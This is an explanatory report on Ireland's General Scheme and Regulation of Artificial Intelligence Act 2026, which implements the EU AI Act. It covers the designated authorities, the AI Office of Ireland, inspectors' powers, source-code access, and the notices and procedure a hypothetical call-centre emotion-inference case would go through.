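# Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill: the General Scheme and its provisions

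## What the General Scheme is and what the EU AI Act left to Ireland

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) is a 180-page outline of the law Ireland uses to enforce the EU AI Act. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, allows others under strict duties and leaves most alone. The department published its outline on 4 February 2026. A Bill followed in June and became the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (the Irish Act) in July. The Irish Act sets up a coordinating body, the AI Office of Ireland, gives existing regulators powers to inspect AI systems and order corrections, and creates a procedure for fining firms that break the AI Act.

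For example, a Dublin company might sell software that infers call-centre workers' emotions from their voices, which employers use to score their staff. The company would be breaking EU law, because Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, but Irish law determines what anyone can do about it.

### Why an EU regulation needs an Irish statute

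An EU directive sets a result that each member state must write into its own law. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies in every member state as it stands. Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, therefore treat the duties on AI firms as already part of Irish law. A company accused of breaking the Act's rules on emotion recognition could not defend itself by pointing out that no Irish statute mentioned the practice.

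For most AI systems, though, the EU relies on national inspectors, and three articles of the AI Act leave the arrangements to member states. Article 70 requires each country to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. One market surveillance authority must be the single point of contact for the European Commission and other member states, and all the authorities must have adequate staff and money. Article 74 brings AI systems under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, and the powers they provide. Article 99 sets the maximum administrative fines but requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

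The EU AI Act does not settle which Irish body deals with a call centre, or which judge may issue a warrant to search the company's office. The explanatory memorandum that the Oireachtas (2026), the Irish parliament, published with the Bill lists provisions on these matters, including a statutory AI office, powers for the authorities, cooperation between them, and penalties. Only the AI office goes beyond what the EU asked for. As Lynch and Davis point out, the AI Act does not require a national office, and Ireland's follows from a Government decision.

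The AI Act's ban on emotion inference at work has applied since 2 February 2025. Ireland named its first market surveillance authorities that July, but they could not use notices or fines against the company until the Irish Act provided for them on 31 July 2026. For almost eighteen months, the software was unlawful under the AI Act, but Ireland had no procedure for fining its seller under that law.

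### The classes of AI system and their dates

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by the risk they pose. Article 5 prohibits practices including social scoring and emotion inference at work or in education. High-risk AI systems are lawful, but before selling one a provider has to assess its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and arrange for human oversight. A system is high-risk because of the product it is part of, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because of its use, such as in hiring or border control (Annex III). Article 50 sets transparency duties for chatbots and generators of synthetic content, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems, including spam filters, carry few or no duties. The European Commission enforces a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run.

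The rules depend on how a system is used as well as on its technology. If the call centre used the same software on its customers instead of its staff, the workplace ban would no longer apply. The system would normally count as high-risk, because Annex III covers emotion recognition, and the call centre would have to tell callers it was using it.

The duties start on different dates, some of which changed while Ireland was legislating. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days after the President of Ireland signed the Irish Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and many national authorities were behind schedule. It also added two prohibited practices.

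| Duties | Start date in the AI Act of 2024 | Start date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New prohibitions: AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
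| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems by product (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some published timelines differ from the adopted regulation, which is the authority on these dates. Lynch and Davis, writing before the final adoption, dated the new prohibitions to 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm overview, gives the correct high-risk dates in its text but the wrong ones in its closing timeline.

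The duty on AI literacy, meaning that staff understand the AI systems they work with, applies to all the classes. It has covered every provider and deployer (a firm or public body that uses an AI system) since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus softened the duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures that support literacy.

The postponement limits the Irish authorities' work in the first sixteen months mostly to prohibited practices and transparency. Section 71 of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) allows an officer to order a firm to remedy breaches of six listed provisions of the AI Act. Five of the six concern high-risk systems, so until December 2027 officers can make such orders only for breaches of Article 50.

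The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment wrote the General Scheme around the dates that applied before the EU's Omnibus changes. A one-page annex notes the Commission's Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 but says that the AI Office and the authorities' powers still had to be in law by 2 August 2026. Any changes required by the final EU text would go to the Government afterwards. The department's notice *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) later promised further legislation for the autumn, partly to take account of the Omnibus. That legislation will probably include a lower ceiling on some fines for firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. It will probably also cover the new procedure by which public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents on high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority.

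### What a General Scheme is

An Irish minister planning a new law usually first publishes a General Scheme, which is a set of numbered heads. A typical head opens with the words "To provide that", states a rule in nearly finished legal language, and ends with an explanatory note, which often names the older statute used as a model. Government lawyers then turn the heads into the sections of a Bill.

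A General Scheme has no legal force. Its main use is to let a parliamentary committee and the public comment while the text is still easy to change. A Bill is a formal proposal that the two houses of the Oireachtas, the Dáil and the Seanad, debate and may amend. It becomes an Act when the President signs it. Even then, its sections may not take effect until a minister commences them by order, as section 1 of the Irish Act provides.

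The General Scheme is visibly a draft. Its definitions cite a statutory instrument numbered "XXX", and Head 106 is in Part 5 but deals with payments "pursuant to Part 6". The Scheme has 113 heads, including two with lettered numbers, and 49 of them concern fines.

| Part of the General Scheme | Heads | Purpose | Place in the Irish Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary and general | 1–6 | Title, commencement, definitions, service of documents | Part 1 |
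| 2. AI Office of Ireland | 7–37 and 10A | The office, its board and its coordinating role | Parts 2 and 3 |
| 3. Market surveillance | 38–49 and 40A | Tasks of the authorities, the Central Bank's role, cooperation, complaints | Parts 4 and 8 |
| 4. Supervision and enforcement | 50–57 | Inspectors, their powers and their notices | Parts 5 and 7 |
| 5. Administrative sanctions | 58–106 | Fines, independent adjudicators, court review | Part 6 |
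| 6. Notifying authorities | 107–110 | Functions, powers and impartiality | No Part of its own |
| 7. Funding | 111 | A levy on regulated firms | No section with that title |
| 8. Amendments to other Acts | None numbered | Freedom of information; other amendments left to drafting | Part 10 |

The General Scheme has no head corresponding to Part 9 of the Irish Act, which gives the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission its own fining procedure.

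### From the first decisions to commencement

In May 2024 the department asked the public how Ireland should organise its authorities under the EU AI Act. On 4 March 2025 the Government chose a distributed model, in which existing regulators enforce the Act in their own sectors, and in July it added a central coordinating body. Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025, a set of ministerial regulations, designated the first authorities. The official gazette published it on 29 July, four days before the EU's deadline for naming them.

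The minister, Peter Burke, referred the General Scheme to the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment on 28 January 2026, a week before publication. The committee held hearings on 4 February, 15 April, 6 May and 13 May, and invited written submissions. It had still not published a report by 23 June, the date of Lynch and Davis's briefing and the day before the Dáil was due to begin its debate, and it appears not to have published one since.

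The same hearings covered a second outline, the General Scheme of the Data Bill 2025. Burke had intended to merge the two, and the Government's legislative programme for summer 2026 still listed a combined "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill and Non-Personal Data Bill". The Bill that appeared in June contained none of the data provisions. Lynch and Davis record the change without giving a reason. The August deadline is an obvious possible reason, but this is a guess.

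Bill No. 69 of 2026 came out on 19 June, with 139 sections in ten Parts and four Schedules. Niamh Smyth, the Minister of State responsible for AI, opened the Second Stage debate, which covers a Bill's general principles. According to The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026), she described the Bill as essential to protecting citizens while supporting innovation. President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July, and it became Act No. 31 of 2026. Neither house amended the Bill, which the law firm Matheson called somewhat unusual in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). Any differences between the General Scheme and the Act therefore arose during drafting, before either house debated the Bill.

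The Act also commenced quickly. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026), S.I. No. 403, brought nearly all of it into operation on 31 July. The order left out two paragraphs of section 78, which defines the "applicable market surveillance authority" for the Part on fines, so some authorities may not yet be able to use the fines procedure. The department's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026) set the same date for establishing the AI Office. S.I. No. 405, the department's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), designated further market surveillance authorities. Ireland's enforcement law was therefore in operation two days before 2 August. Data Protection Report expected market surveillance authorities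 to have their powers from that date, but expected most member states not to be ready by then.

### Whether the Irish Act adds obligations

In *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment called the Bill "a technical implementing measure" that "does not add to the obligations placed on regulated entities". The Department repeated the sentence after the President signed the Bill.

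The statement is true of AI systems themselves. The AI Act alone determines what the company may sell and to whom, and every order that an officer can make under section 71 is based on articles of that Act. The Government kept to the Act's requirements, though some parliamentarians had been open to going further. According to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*, a different committee, the Joint Committee on AI, recommended in December 2025 that Ireland treat the Act as a "minimum baseline".

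The statement is much weaker once an authority starts investigating a firm. Section 70 makes it a criminal offence for a company to refuse an officer's request for its records without a reasonable excuse, and sections 71 and 72 do the same for ignoring an officer's notice. Directors who consented to an offence can be personally liable. EU law requires Ireland to have effective penalties but does not prescribe prosecution or prison terms, which are Irish choices.

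The department could reply that most of these sections impose sanctions rather than obligations, and that they will never affect a firm that obeys the AI Act and answers its regulator. Section 104 is an exception, because it makes it an offence to disclose an adjudicator's finding before the authority has published it. A firm could comply with every article of the AI Act and still commit this offence, so "does not add to the obligations" is wrong if read literally.

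On levies, the final text is closer to the department's claim than the General Scheme was. Head 111 of the Scheme would have let any authority that already charged its sector a levy extend it to the firms it supervises under the AI Act, whether or not they had done anything wrong. No levy appears among the section titles of the Irish Act.

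## Which authority is responsible and how the authorities work together

In Ireland, thirteen existing public bodies act as market surveillance authorities for AI, each in its own sector, and the AI Office of Ireland coordinates them. Which authority can investigate a firm depends on what the firm's AI system does and where people use it.

### Finding the responsible authority

The first thing to check is whether the AI is part of a product in Section A of Annex I, such as a toy or a lift. If it is, the body that already inspects the product for safety is also responsible for the AI. Article 74(3) of the AI Act makes this the default, and Ireland kept to it. For other AI systems, the answer depends mostly on the sector. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment set out the allocation in its notes to Head 38 of the General Scheme:

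| Authority | Products (Annex I) | Uses (Annex III), prohibited practices and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Authority | Machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres; non-domestic protective equipment and gas appliances | None |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Toys; domestic protective equipment and gas appliances | None |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics | None |
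| Marine Survey Office | Recreational craft | None |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Cableways | None |
| Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) | Radio equipment | Digital infrastructure |
| Central Bank of Ireland | None | Prohibited practices and Annex III point 5 uses, such as credit scoring, in the financial services it regulates |
| Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator) | None | Transparency and certain prohibited practices on online platforms, in audiovisual media and in radio |
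| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | None | Supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Data Protection Commission | None | Certain prohibited practices and certain Annex III uses |
| Health Service Executive | None | Essential public health services and emergency triage |
| National Transport Authority | None | Road traffic |
| Workplace Relations Commission | None | Employment; emotion inference at work |

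For some products, the responsible authority depends on where they are used. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission is responsible for an AI-controlled gas boiler in a house, and the Health and Safety Authority for one in a factory. The entry for machinery is already less important because, as Lynch and Davis report, the Digital Omnibus removed AI-enabled machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

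An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) in August gave the number of national competent authorities as fifteen. This is almost certainly higher than thirteen because "competent authority" also includes notifying authorities. The department's list of September 2025, which Lynch and Davis reproduce, has fifteen names, made up of the thirteen in the table plus the Minister for Enterprise and the Minister for Transport, who are both notifying authorities. The list predates the AI Office, which would bring the total to sixteen.

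The thirteen authorities received their formal roles in stages. Statutory Instrument 366 of July 2025 designated the six product regulators, the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission. The other five, including the Workplace Relations Commission, had the Government's agreement that month but needed an amending instrument, which Lynch and Davis still described as pending in June 2026. That instrument was presumably S.I. No. 405 of 2026. If so, the ban on emotion inference at work applied for well over a year before the Workplace Relations Commission, which is meant to enforce it, was formally designated.

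### Who would investigate the call-centre software

The Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes and inspects workplaces, is responsible for the AI Act's ban on emotion inference in employment (Article 5(1)(f)). It would therefore oversee the Dublin company that sells the call-centre software. This would be unfamiliar work for the Commission, which normally deals with employers, not their software suppliers.

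The Workplace Relations Commission's remit over prohibited practices covers only emotion inference. Article 5 also bans the use of biometric data to deduce certain sensitive traits, including religion and trade union membership. If the company added a feature that guessed from workers' voices whether they belonged to a union, the Workplace Relations Commission's entry in the table would not cover it. The Data Protection Commission's entry might, but the General Scheme gives that body "certain parts" of the prohibited practices and of Annex III without listing them.

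The Data Protection Commission could act on the original software too. Recordings of identifiable workers are personal data, so it could investigate both the company and the call centre under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Two authorities could therefore investigate the same product under different laws.

Other variations are harder to place:

- If the call centre used the software on its customers, which would make it high-risk, the responsible authority is unclear. Article 74(8) of the AI Act gives data protection authorities the biometric systems used in law enforcement, border control and justice, which does not describe a call centre. The Central Bank might be responsible if the callers were a bank's customers. For a retailer's customers, the table names nobody, unless the Data Protection Commission's unlisted parts include them.
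- Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion inference in schools as well as at work, but the Workplace Relations Commission covers only employment.
- Article 50, on transparency, appears only in the entry for Coimisiún na Meán, and only for platforms and broadcasters. An ordinary shop's chatbot has no visible supervisor.

The designation regulations, not the notes to Head 38, determine the authorities' remits, so they may close some of these gaps. The third gap matters most for now, because before December 2027 officers can order a firm to remedy only breaches of Article 50.

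### The AI Office of Ireland

The AI Office's legal name is Oifig IS na hÉireann, because new Irish public bodies must have names in Irish ("IS" stands for *intleacht shaorga*, artificial intelligence). It is separate from the European Commission's EU AI Office. Under Head 9, its main functions were to support consistent enforcement, help the authorities cooperate, promote AI innovation and literacy, and give the authorities access to technical expertise. Section 9 of the Act adds raising public awareness, advising the Minister and supporting joint investigations.

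The smaller authorities will probably notice the expertise function first. The AI Office is to keep a central pool of technical, legal and regulatory specialists, so the Workplace Relations Commission, for example, would not have to hire its own engineers to examine a voice model. Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires competent authorities to have enough staff permanently available with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Lynch and Davis suggest that the pool may be Ireland's way of meeting this requirement. Whether the pool meets it depends on the meaning of "permanently available", since thirteen authorities may need the same few specialists at the same time.

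The AI Office is formally a market surveillance authority, although it has no products or uses to supervise. It has this status because only a market surveillance authority can be the single point of contact, a role the Minister for Enterprise had held in the interim and the Government wanted the AI Office to take over. The note to Head 9 says that the office has no sector "at this point in time". Head 10 would let the Minister add functions by order, but only incidental ones, so giving the office its own sector would probably require a new designation.

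The Act gives the Minister less control over the chief executive than the General Scheme did. Under the General Scheme, the Minister would have appointed the chief executive after a public competition and could have removed them whenever this appeared "necessary for the effective performance" of the office's functions. Under the Act, the board appoints the chief executive with the Minister's consent and decides on removal after considering the Minister's view. The Minister could still designate the first chief executive before the office opened.

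The board has seven members, including the chairperson. The Minister chose the first members directly, but later ones will come through the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body. The Act staggers the first terms so that the seats do not all become vacant at once. It limits ordinary members to eight years, where the General Scheme allowed ten. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the first appointments on 5 August, five days after the office was established.

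### Independence and ministerial directions

Under Head 8 of the General Scheme, the AI Office would operate independently. However, Head 10A let the Minister direct the Office in writing to comply with specified Government policies, and the Office had to obey. The only safeguard was that the Minister had to make each direction public by laying a copy before both houses of the Oireachtas.

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment justified this as a way to "balance the operational independence of the Office" with consistency in carrying out Government policy. It took the wording from section 20 of the Competition and Consumer Protection Act 2014, so the power was not new in Irish law. But Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires competent authorities, which formally include the AI Office, to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Head 10A had no exception for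 any of the office's functions, so a Minister could in principle have cited Government policy to influence which authorities received expert help or how the office assigned the independent adjudicators in the fines procedure.

The Act keeps the power but greatly narrows it. Under section 9(5), the office is independent, subject to the rest of the Act. Section 11 lets the Minister require it to "comply with such policies of the Government relating to AI" as are relevant to its functions. According to Lynch and Davis, the Minister may not give directions about the Part on adjudication and fines, or about the office's work in coordinating the authorities, helping them share information or giving them access to experts.

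That leaves the Minister able to give directions mainly on promotion, public awareness and advice. The Minister could direct the AI Office to concentrate its literacy work on small firms, but could not order it to withhold an engineer from the inspectors examining the call-centre software. The joint committee's public consultation asked about the office's role, but no outcome has been published, so it is unclear whether criticism in the consultation led to the change.

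The Government keeps some indirect influence over the office. Section 9(2) requires the office to have regard to Government policies in all its functions, including those that the Minister cannot give directions about. The office also needs ministerial approval for its staff numbers. Freedom of information law covers only records of the office's general administration, so outsiders will find it harder to see how much this influence matters in practice.

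### What the authorities must do together and what they may do

Some forms of cooperation are mandatory. Head 34 requires the AI Office to set up and chair a Cooperation Forum of all the competent authorities and to convene it at least quarterly. Head 41 requires the market surveillance authorities to take part. They only have to attend, because the forum can discuss how to interpret the AI Act but cannot impose an interpretation on a member. Section 45 of the Act establishes the forum.

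Head 41 also requires market surveillance authorities to send the AI Office whatever they report to the European Commission, and allows the office to issue guidelines on the format. Section 60 of the Act is more specific, requiring authorities to send copies of their annual market surveillance reports to the AI Office and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission.

Under Head 37, the AI Office must keep a national register, and the authorities must send their information to it electronically. The register records "all instances of prohibited AI practices", along with high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic, which the AI Act requires countries to register nationally. Section 43 of the Act adds serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The call-centre software would belong on the register, but it is unclear when, because an "instance"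 could mean a confirmed breach or one that an inspector only suspects. The difference would matter to the company because Head 37 allows public access to the register where appropriate, subject to confidentiality.

The other means are optional. Under Head 47, competent authorities "may" make cooperation agreements. Any agreement must let each party share information that another needs, and let a party refrain from acting where it is satisfied that another is dealing with the matter. The parties must send the agreement to their Ministers within a month and publish it online. The Workplace Relations Commission and the Data Protection Commission could use one to decide which of them would lead on the call-centre software.

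Such an agreement would give the company little protection. Under Head 47, an authority's failure to follow an agreement does not invalidate its use of its powers. If the Data Protection Commission promised not to investigate and then did, the company could not have the investigation set aside on that ground. Section 63 of the Act adds the AI Office, fundamental rights bodies, the police and the tax authority to the possible partners.

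Heads 36 and 49 permit the sharing of personal data but do not require it. The AI Office and the competent authorities may pass data to one another, to fundamental rights bodies and to EU bodies where they consider it necessary and proportionate. The test is lower for disclosures to the police about a crime, where it is enough that sharing "may be" necessary and proportionate. For example, if a call-centre worker complained to the Data Protection Commission, it could forward the complaint, with the worker's name, to the Workplace Relations Commission, but would have to tell the worker if practicable. Head 49 also lets an authority disclose personal data to an economic operator, which could be the company the worker complained about. The necessity test should normally prevent that, but the head has no specific rule to protect a complainant's identity.

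The Central Bank needed a separate provision because its staff are under a strict statutory duty of secrecy. Head 40 amends the Central Bank Act 1942 to let the Bank share confidential information with others who apply the AI Act, as far as EU law allows.

Head 45 deals with software built on a general-purpose AI model. If a company builds its product on another firm's model, Irish inspectors may be unable to get the technical documents they need. The head lets them ask for help from the EU AI Office, which supervises such models and can demand information from their providers. Any duty on the Office to answer has to come from the AI Act, because an Irish statute cannot bind an EU body.

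None of these provisions lets the AI Office settle a dispute over which authority is responsible. The note to Head 9 says that the office "will not direct enforcement at a sectoral level". If two authorities both claimed or both declined the call-centre case, the office could bring them together and advise them, but it could not assign the case.

### The sandbox, notifying authorities and funding

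A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which firms can develop and test AI systems before selling them. Head 35 required the AI Office to set one up in Ireland, join one at EU level, or both, and allowed the office to give small firms priority. Section 46 of the Act also provides for one or more sandboxes, but the Minister sets the detailed rules in regulations, instead of the office setting them in guidelines. Lynch and Davis point out that the section omits the priority for small firms. Article 62 of the EU AI Act requires that priority anyway. The Data Protection Commission must help supervise any sandbox that uses personal data.

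Heads 107 to 110 concern Ireland's four notifying authorities, which are the two Ministers, ComReg and the Health Products Regulatory Authority. They can audit the assessment organisations they have approved, and suspend or withdraw approval. They must avoid conflicts of interest with those organisations. They would not be involved in the call-centre case, because no assessment can make a prohibited practice lawful.

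The levy proposed in Head 111 would have helped authorities that already charge their sectors, such as the Central Bank and ComReg, but not bodies that depend on the state budget, such as the Workplace Relations Commission. The Act appears to have dropped the levy, so the authorities will probably have to pay for their AI work from existing budgets or ask for more funding. The AI Office relies on public money, which Head 27 would provide as an annual grant. Fines go to the Exchequer, so no authority can finance itself by imposing them.

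### Whether to spread enforcement across sectors

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment calls the distributed model "the most efficient and proportionate approach". The case for this model is strongest for products. A regulator has to understand insulin pumps to judge the AI in one, and the Health Products Regulatory Authority already does. A single agency would have to learn about medical devices, lifts and bank lending at the same time. Under the distributed model, manufacturers also keep dealing with a regulator they know.

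Spain nevertheless created a dedicated agency, AESIA, which Lynch and Davis describe as the first of its kind in a member state. Such an agency can keep its specialists together and interpret each article once. The department's claim about efficiency is hard to test against this alternative because Lynch and Davis could find no published regulatory impact analysis for the Bill and did not have time for a detailed comparison with other countries.

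The distributed model looks weakest on prohibited practices and transparency, because enforcing those rules depends little on sector knowledge. Deciding whether software infers emotions from a voice takes the same technical work in a bank, a school or a shop. Different authorities may do that work separately and reach different answers, and the AI Office can only encourage them to agree. Another problem is that the Health Service Executive, the authority for emergency triage, could end up inspecting systems it bought, because it also runs the national ambulance service and many public hospitals.

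The shared experts and the forum should reduce these risks, as long as the AI Office has enough staff and the authorities follow its advice. But the model will first be tested in the areas where it is weakest, because the high-risk duties have been postponed and the product regulators, for whom it works best, have little to enforce before August 2028.

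## How a breach is investigated and ordered to stop

The Workplace Relations Commission may investigate the call-centre software on its own initiative, but it first has to know about the software. The General Scheme sets out four ways an authority might learn of a possible breach.

### What can start a case

Under Head 48, anyone who believes that a firm has broken the AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, so a trade union could complain on behalf of the call-centre workers. An employee who reports a breach has a whistleblower's legal protection, for example against dismissal. Section 61 of the Act that the Oireachtas passed also lets people complain to the AI Office, which can forward the complaint to the right authority. That should help workers who don't know which of the thirteen authorities to contact. However, an authority may decide to take no further action, and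 section 61 does not require it to tell the complainant why.

Head 42 covers serious incidents, which are failures of an AI system that lead to a death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as it finds that the system caused or probably caused it. The report must come no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died, or 2 days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. These limits come from Article 73 of the AI Act, and section 57 of the Irish Act does not repeat them.

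Under Head 44, a fundamental rights body can ask an authority to test a high-risk system if the system's documents do not show whether someone has broken fundamental rights law. Ireland has nine such bodies, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and the Ombudsman for Children, and they can demand these documents. The head was unclear on whether the authority could refuse to test. It allowed the authority to give reasons for taking no action, but the note by the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment stated that the authority "must then carry out the testing". Section 59 suggests the authority has discretion, since it has to organise a test only if it has itself proposed one. A body that was refused could argue that Article 77(3) of the AI Act requires testing.

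Head 54 covers doubtful classifications. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists its use. For instance, a firm might claim that its recruitment software only reformats CVs. If an authority has sufficient reason to doubt such a claim, it evaluates the system and can require the provider to meet all the high-risk duties by a set date. The Irish Act has no equivalent section, but Article 80 of the AI Act gives authorities the same procedure directly.

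Incident reports, testing requests and reclassification all concern high-risk systems. The call-centre case would most likely begin with a complaint.

### What authorised officers may do

An authority investigates through authorised officers, except for the Central Bank, which uses its own powers. Officers must show their warrant of appointment and identification on request. Under Head 52, they may enter and search premises, copy or remove records, demand information and take samples. The department borrowed most of this from Irish regulations on product safety, which is why the head refers to a product's "constituent materials". Section 70 of the Act suits software better because it lets officers operate a firm's computers and demand passwords, and its definition of a record includes algorithms, data and code.

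The Act also gives officers more freedom to enter business premises. Head 52 limited entry to "all reasonable times" and mentioned force only in connection with a court warrant. Section 70 omits the limit on times and allows reasonable force without a warrant. Officers still need the occupier's consent or a warrant from the District Court, Ireland's lowest court, to enter a private home. The judge must have sworn evidence of reasonable grounds to suspect that the home contains relevant information, a relevant product or proof of a breach. The warrant lasts one month.

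Officers may buy samples under a cover identity. An officer could pose as a call-centre manager, buy a licence for the software and test it on recorded voices. Officers may also work remotely, for example by directing a firm's staff through an inspection over live video.

If an officer takes material that may be covered by legal privilege, it must stay confidential until the High Court decides whether the privilege applies. If an officer compels someone to make a statement, prosecutors generally cannot use it as evidence against that person.

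Head 52 banned obstructing officers but set no penalty. Under section 121 of the Act, obstructing an officer or refusing a request without a reasonable excuse can lead to a fine of €250,000, five years in prison, or both. Ignoring a contravention notice or a prohibition notice, the two main kinds of order an officer can give, carries a much shorter maximum prison sentence of six months.

### When an authority can see source code

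Source code has extra protection because it is often a software firm's most valuable secret. Head 38 allows access to the code of a high-risk system only on a reasoned request and only if two conditions are met, both taken from Article 74(13) of the AI Act:

- Access is necessary to assess whether the system meets the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data governance, human oversight and accuracy. A suspicion that the provider had failed to register the system would not be enough.
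- The authority has exhausted testing, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

An officer who suspected that recruitment software marks down older applicants, for example, would first read the documentation, examine the training data and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in age. If these checks settled the matter, the authority would not need the code. If the results were erratic and the documents could not explain them, both conditions for access to the code would probably be met.

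Section 58 of the Act keeps the conditions and makes it an offence to refuse access. As worded, the offence covers anyone who "does not provide access where requested", and the section provides no appeal for a firm that thinks the conditions are not met. Such a firm could refuse and rely on the general defence of having made all reasonable efforts to comply, or it could seek judicial review.

The conditions would not help the call-centre company if its software counted only as a prohibited system. Section 70 treats code as a record, so an officer could apparently demand the software's code like any other document.

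### The procedure for systems that present a risk

Head 53 restated Article 79 of the AI Act, which deals with systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a system, from a recall, which takes it back from existing customers or disables it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The authority evaluates the system against all the relevant requirements, with special attention to vulnerable groups. If it finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must cooperate with the fundamental rights bodies.
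2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if other EU law requires.
3. If the problem extends beyond Ireland, the authority informs the European Commission and the other member states. The operator must deal with every affected system in the EU.
4. If the operator does not act, the authority restricts, bans, withdraws or recalls the system itself. It notifies the Commission and the other member states of its reasons and of the operator's arguments.
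5. The other member states have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

If there is an objection, the Commission decides under Article 81 of the AI Act whether the measure was justified. For some Annex I products, their own sector's procedure applies instead.

The department knew that Article 79 applied directly but wanted it in Irish law so that authorities would act consistently. The Act leaves it out, which probably makes little difference because the authorities must follow Article 79 anyway.

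### Contravention and prohibition notices

Officers give their orders mainly through two kinds of notice. In the General Scheme, the grounds for them overlapped almost completely. The Act separates them:

| | Contravention notice (Head 55, section 71) | Prohibition notice (Head 56, section 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds in the General Scheme | Any breach of the AI Act or the Irish statute | The same, with an unclear reference to serious risk |
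| Grounds in the Act | Suspected breach of Article 16, 23, 24, 26, 27(3) or 50 | Suspected breach of Article 5, or a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests |
| Possible orders | Remedy the breach, stop supply, withdraw or recall; the Act adds disposal and destruction | Stop supply until the system complies or permanently, withdraw or recall; the Act adds disposal and destruction |
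| When it takes effect | After the appeal period, or on a later date set in the notice; after an appeal, once the court confirms it | On receipt, if the notice so states; otherwise after the appeal period or on a later date set in the notice |
| Time to appeal to the District Court | 14 days (14 working days in the Act) | 7 days (7 working days in the Act) |
| During an appeal | No effect | In the General Scheme, only notices with immediate effect stayed in force; in the Act, an appeal suspends no notice unless the court agrees |
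| Ignoring it without a reasonable excuse | Class A fine (up to €5,000), up to six months in prison, or both | The same; Head 56 named the wrong notice |

The department's first example of a contravention notice concerned a prohibited practice, live biometric identification in public. Under the Act, an officer would have to use a prohibition notice in that case, as in the call-centre case. The company therefore has half as long to appeal and may have to stop selling on the day it receives the notice. This seems reasonable for a practice that is illegal in any form. An officer could also have used a contravention notice under Head 55 to enforce the AI literacy duty, but the Act's grounds are narrower, and neither of its notices covers a breach of that duty alone.

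The law firm William Fry lists three further "graduated instruments" in the Bill. Officers can seize a dangerous product, but must wait for the appeal period to end before destroying it. They can order the removal of online content if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. They can also ask the District Court for a forfeiture order, but only if a product endangers health and safety. Such an order would probably not be available against software that mainly harms workers' privacy.

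### The call-centre case, day by day

The timeline below counts working days from the day the officer serves the notice. The law sets the time limit for an appeal and the minimum time the company has to respond before the notice is served. That minimum comes from Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. The officer chooses the recall deadline, and the other dates are invented.

| Working day | Event |
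|---|---|
| −40 | A call-centre worker complains to the Workplace Relations Commission. |
| −30 | An officer buys a licence under a cover identity and confirms that the software scores workers' emotions. |
| −15 | The officer visits the company's office and copies product documents and customer records. |
| −11 | The officer tells the company what the notice will order and allows it ten working days to respond. |
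| 0 | The officer serves a prohibition notice with immediate effect. The company must stop selling the software at once and recall it by day 10. |
| 5 | The company appeals to the District Court, informs the Workplace Relations Commission and asks the judge to suspend the notice. |
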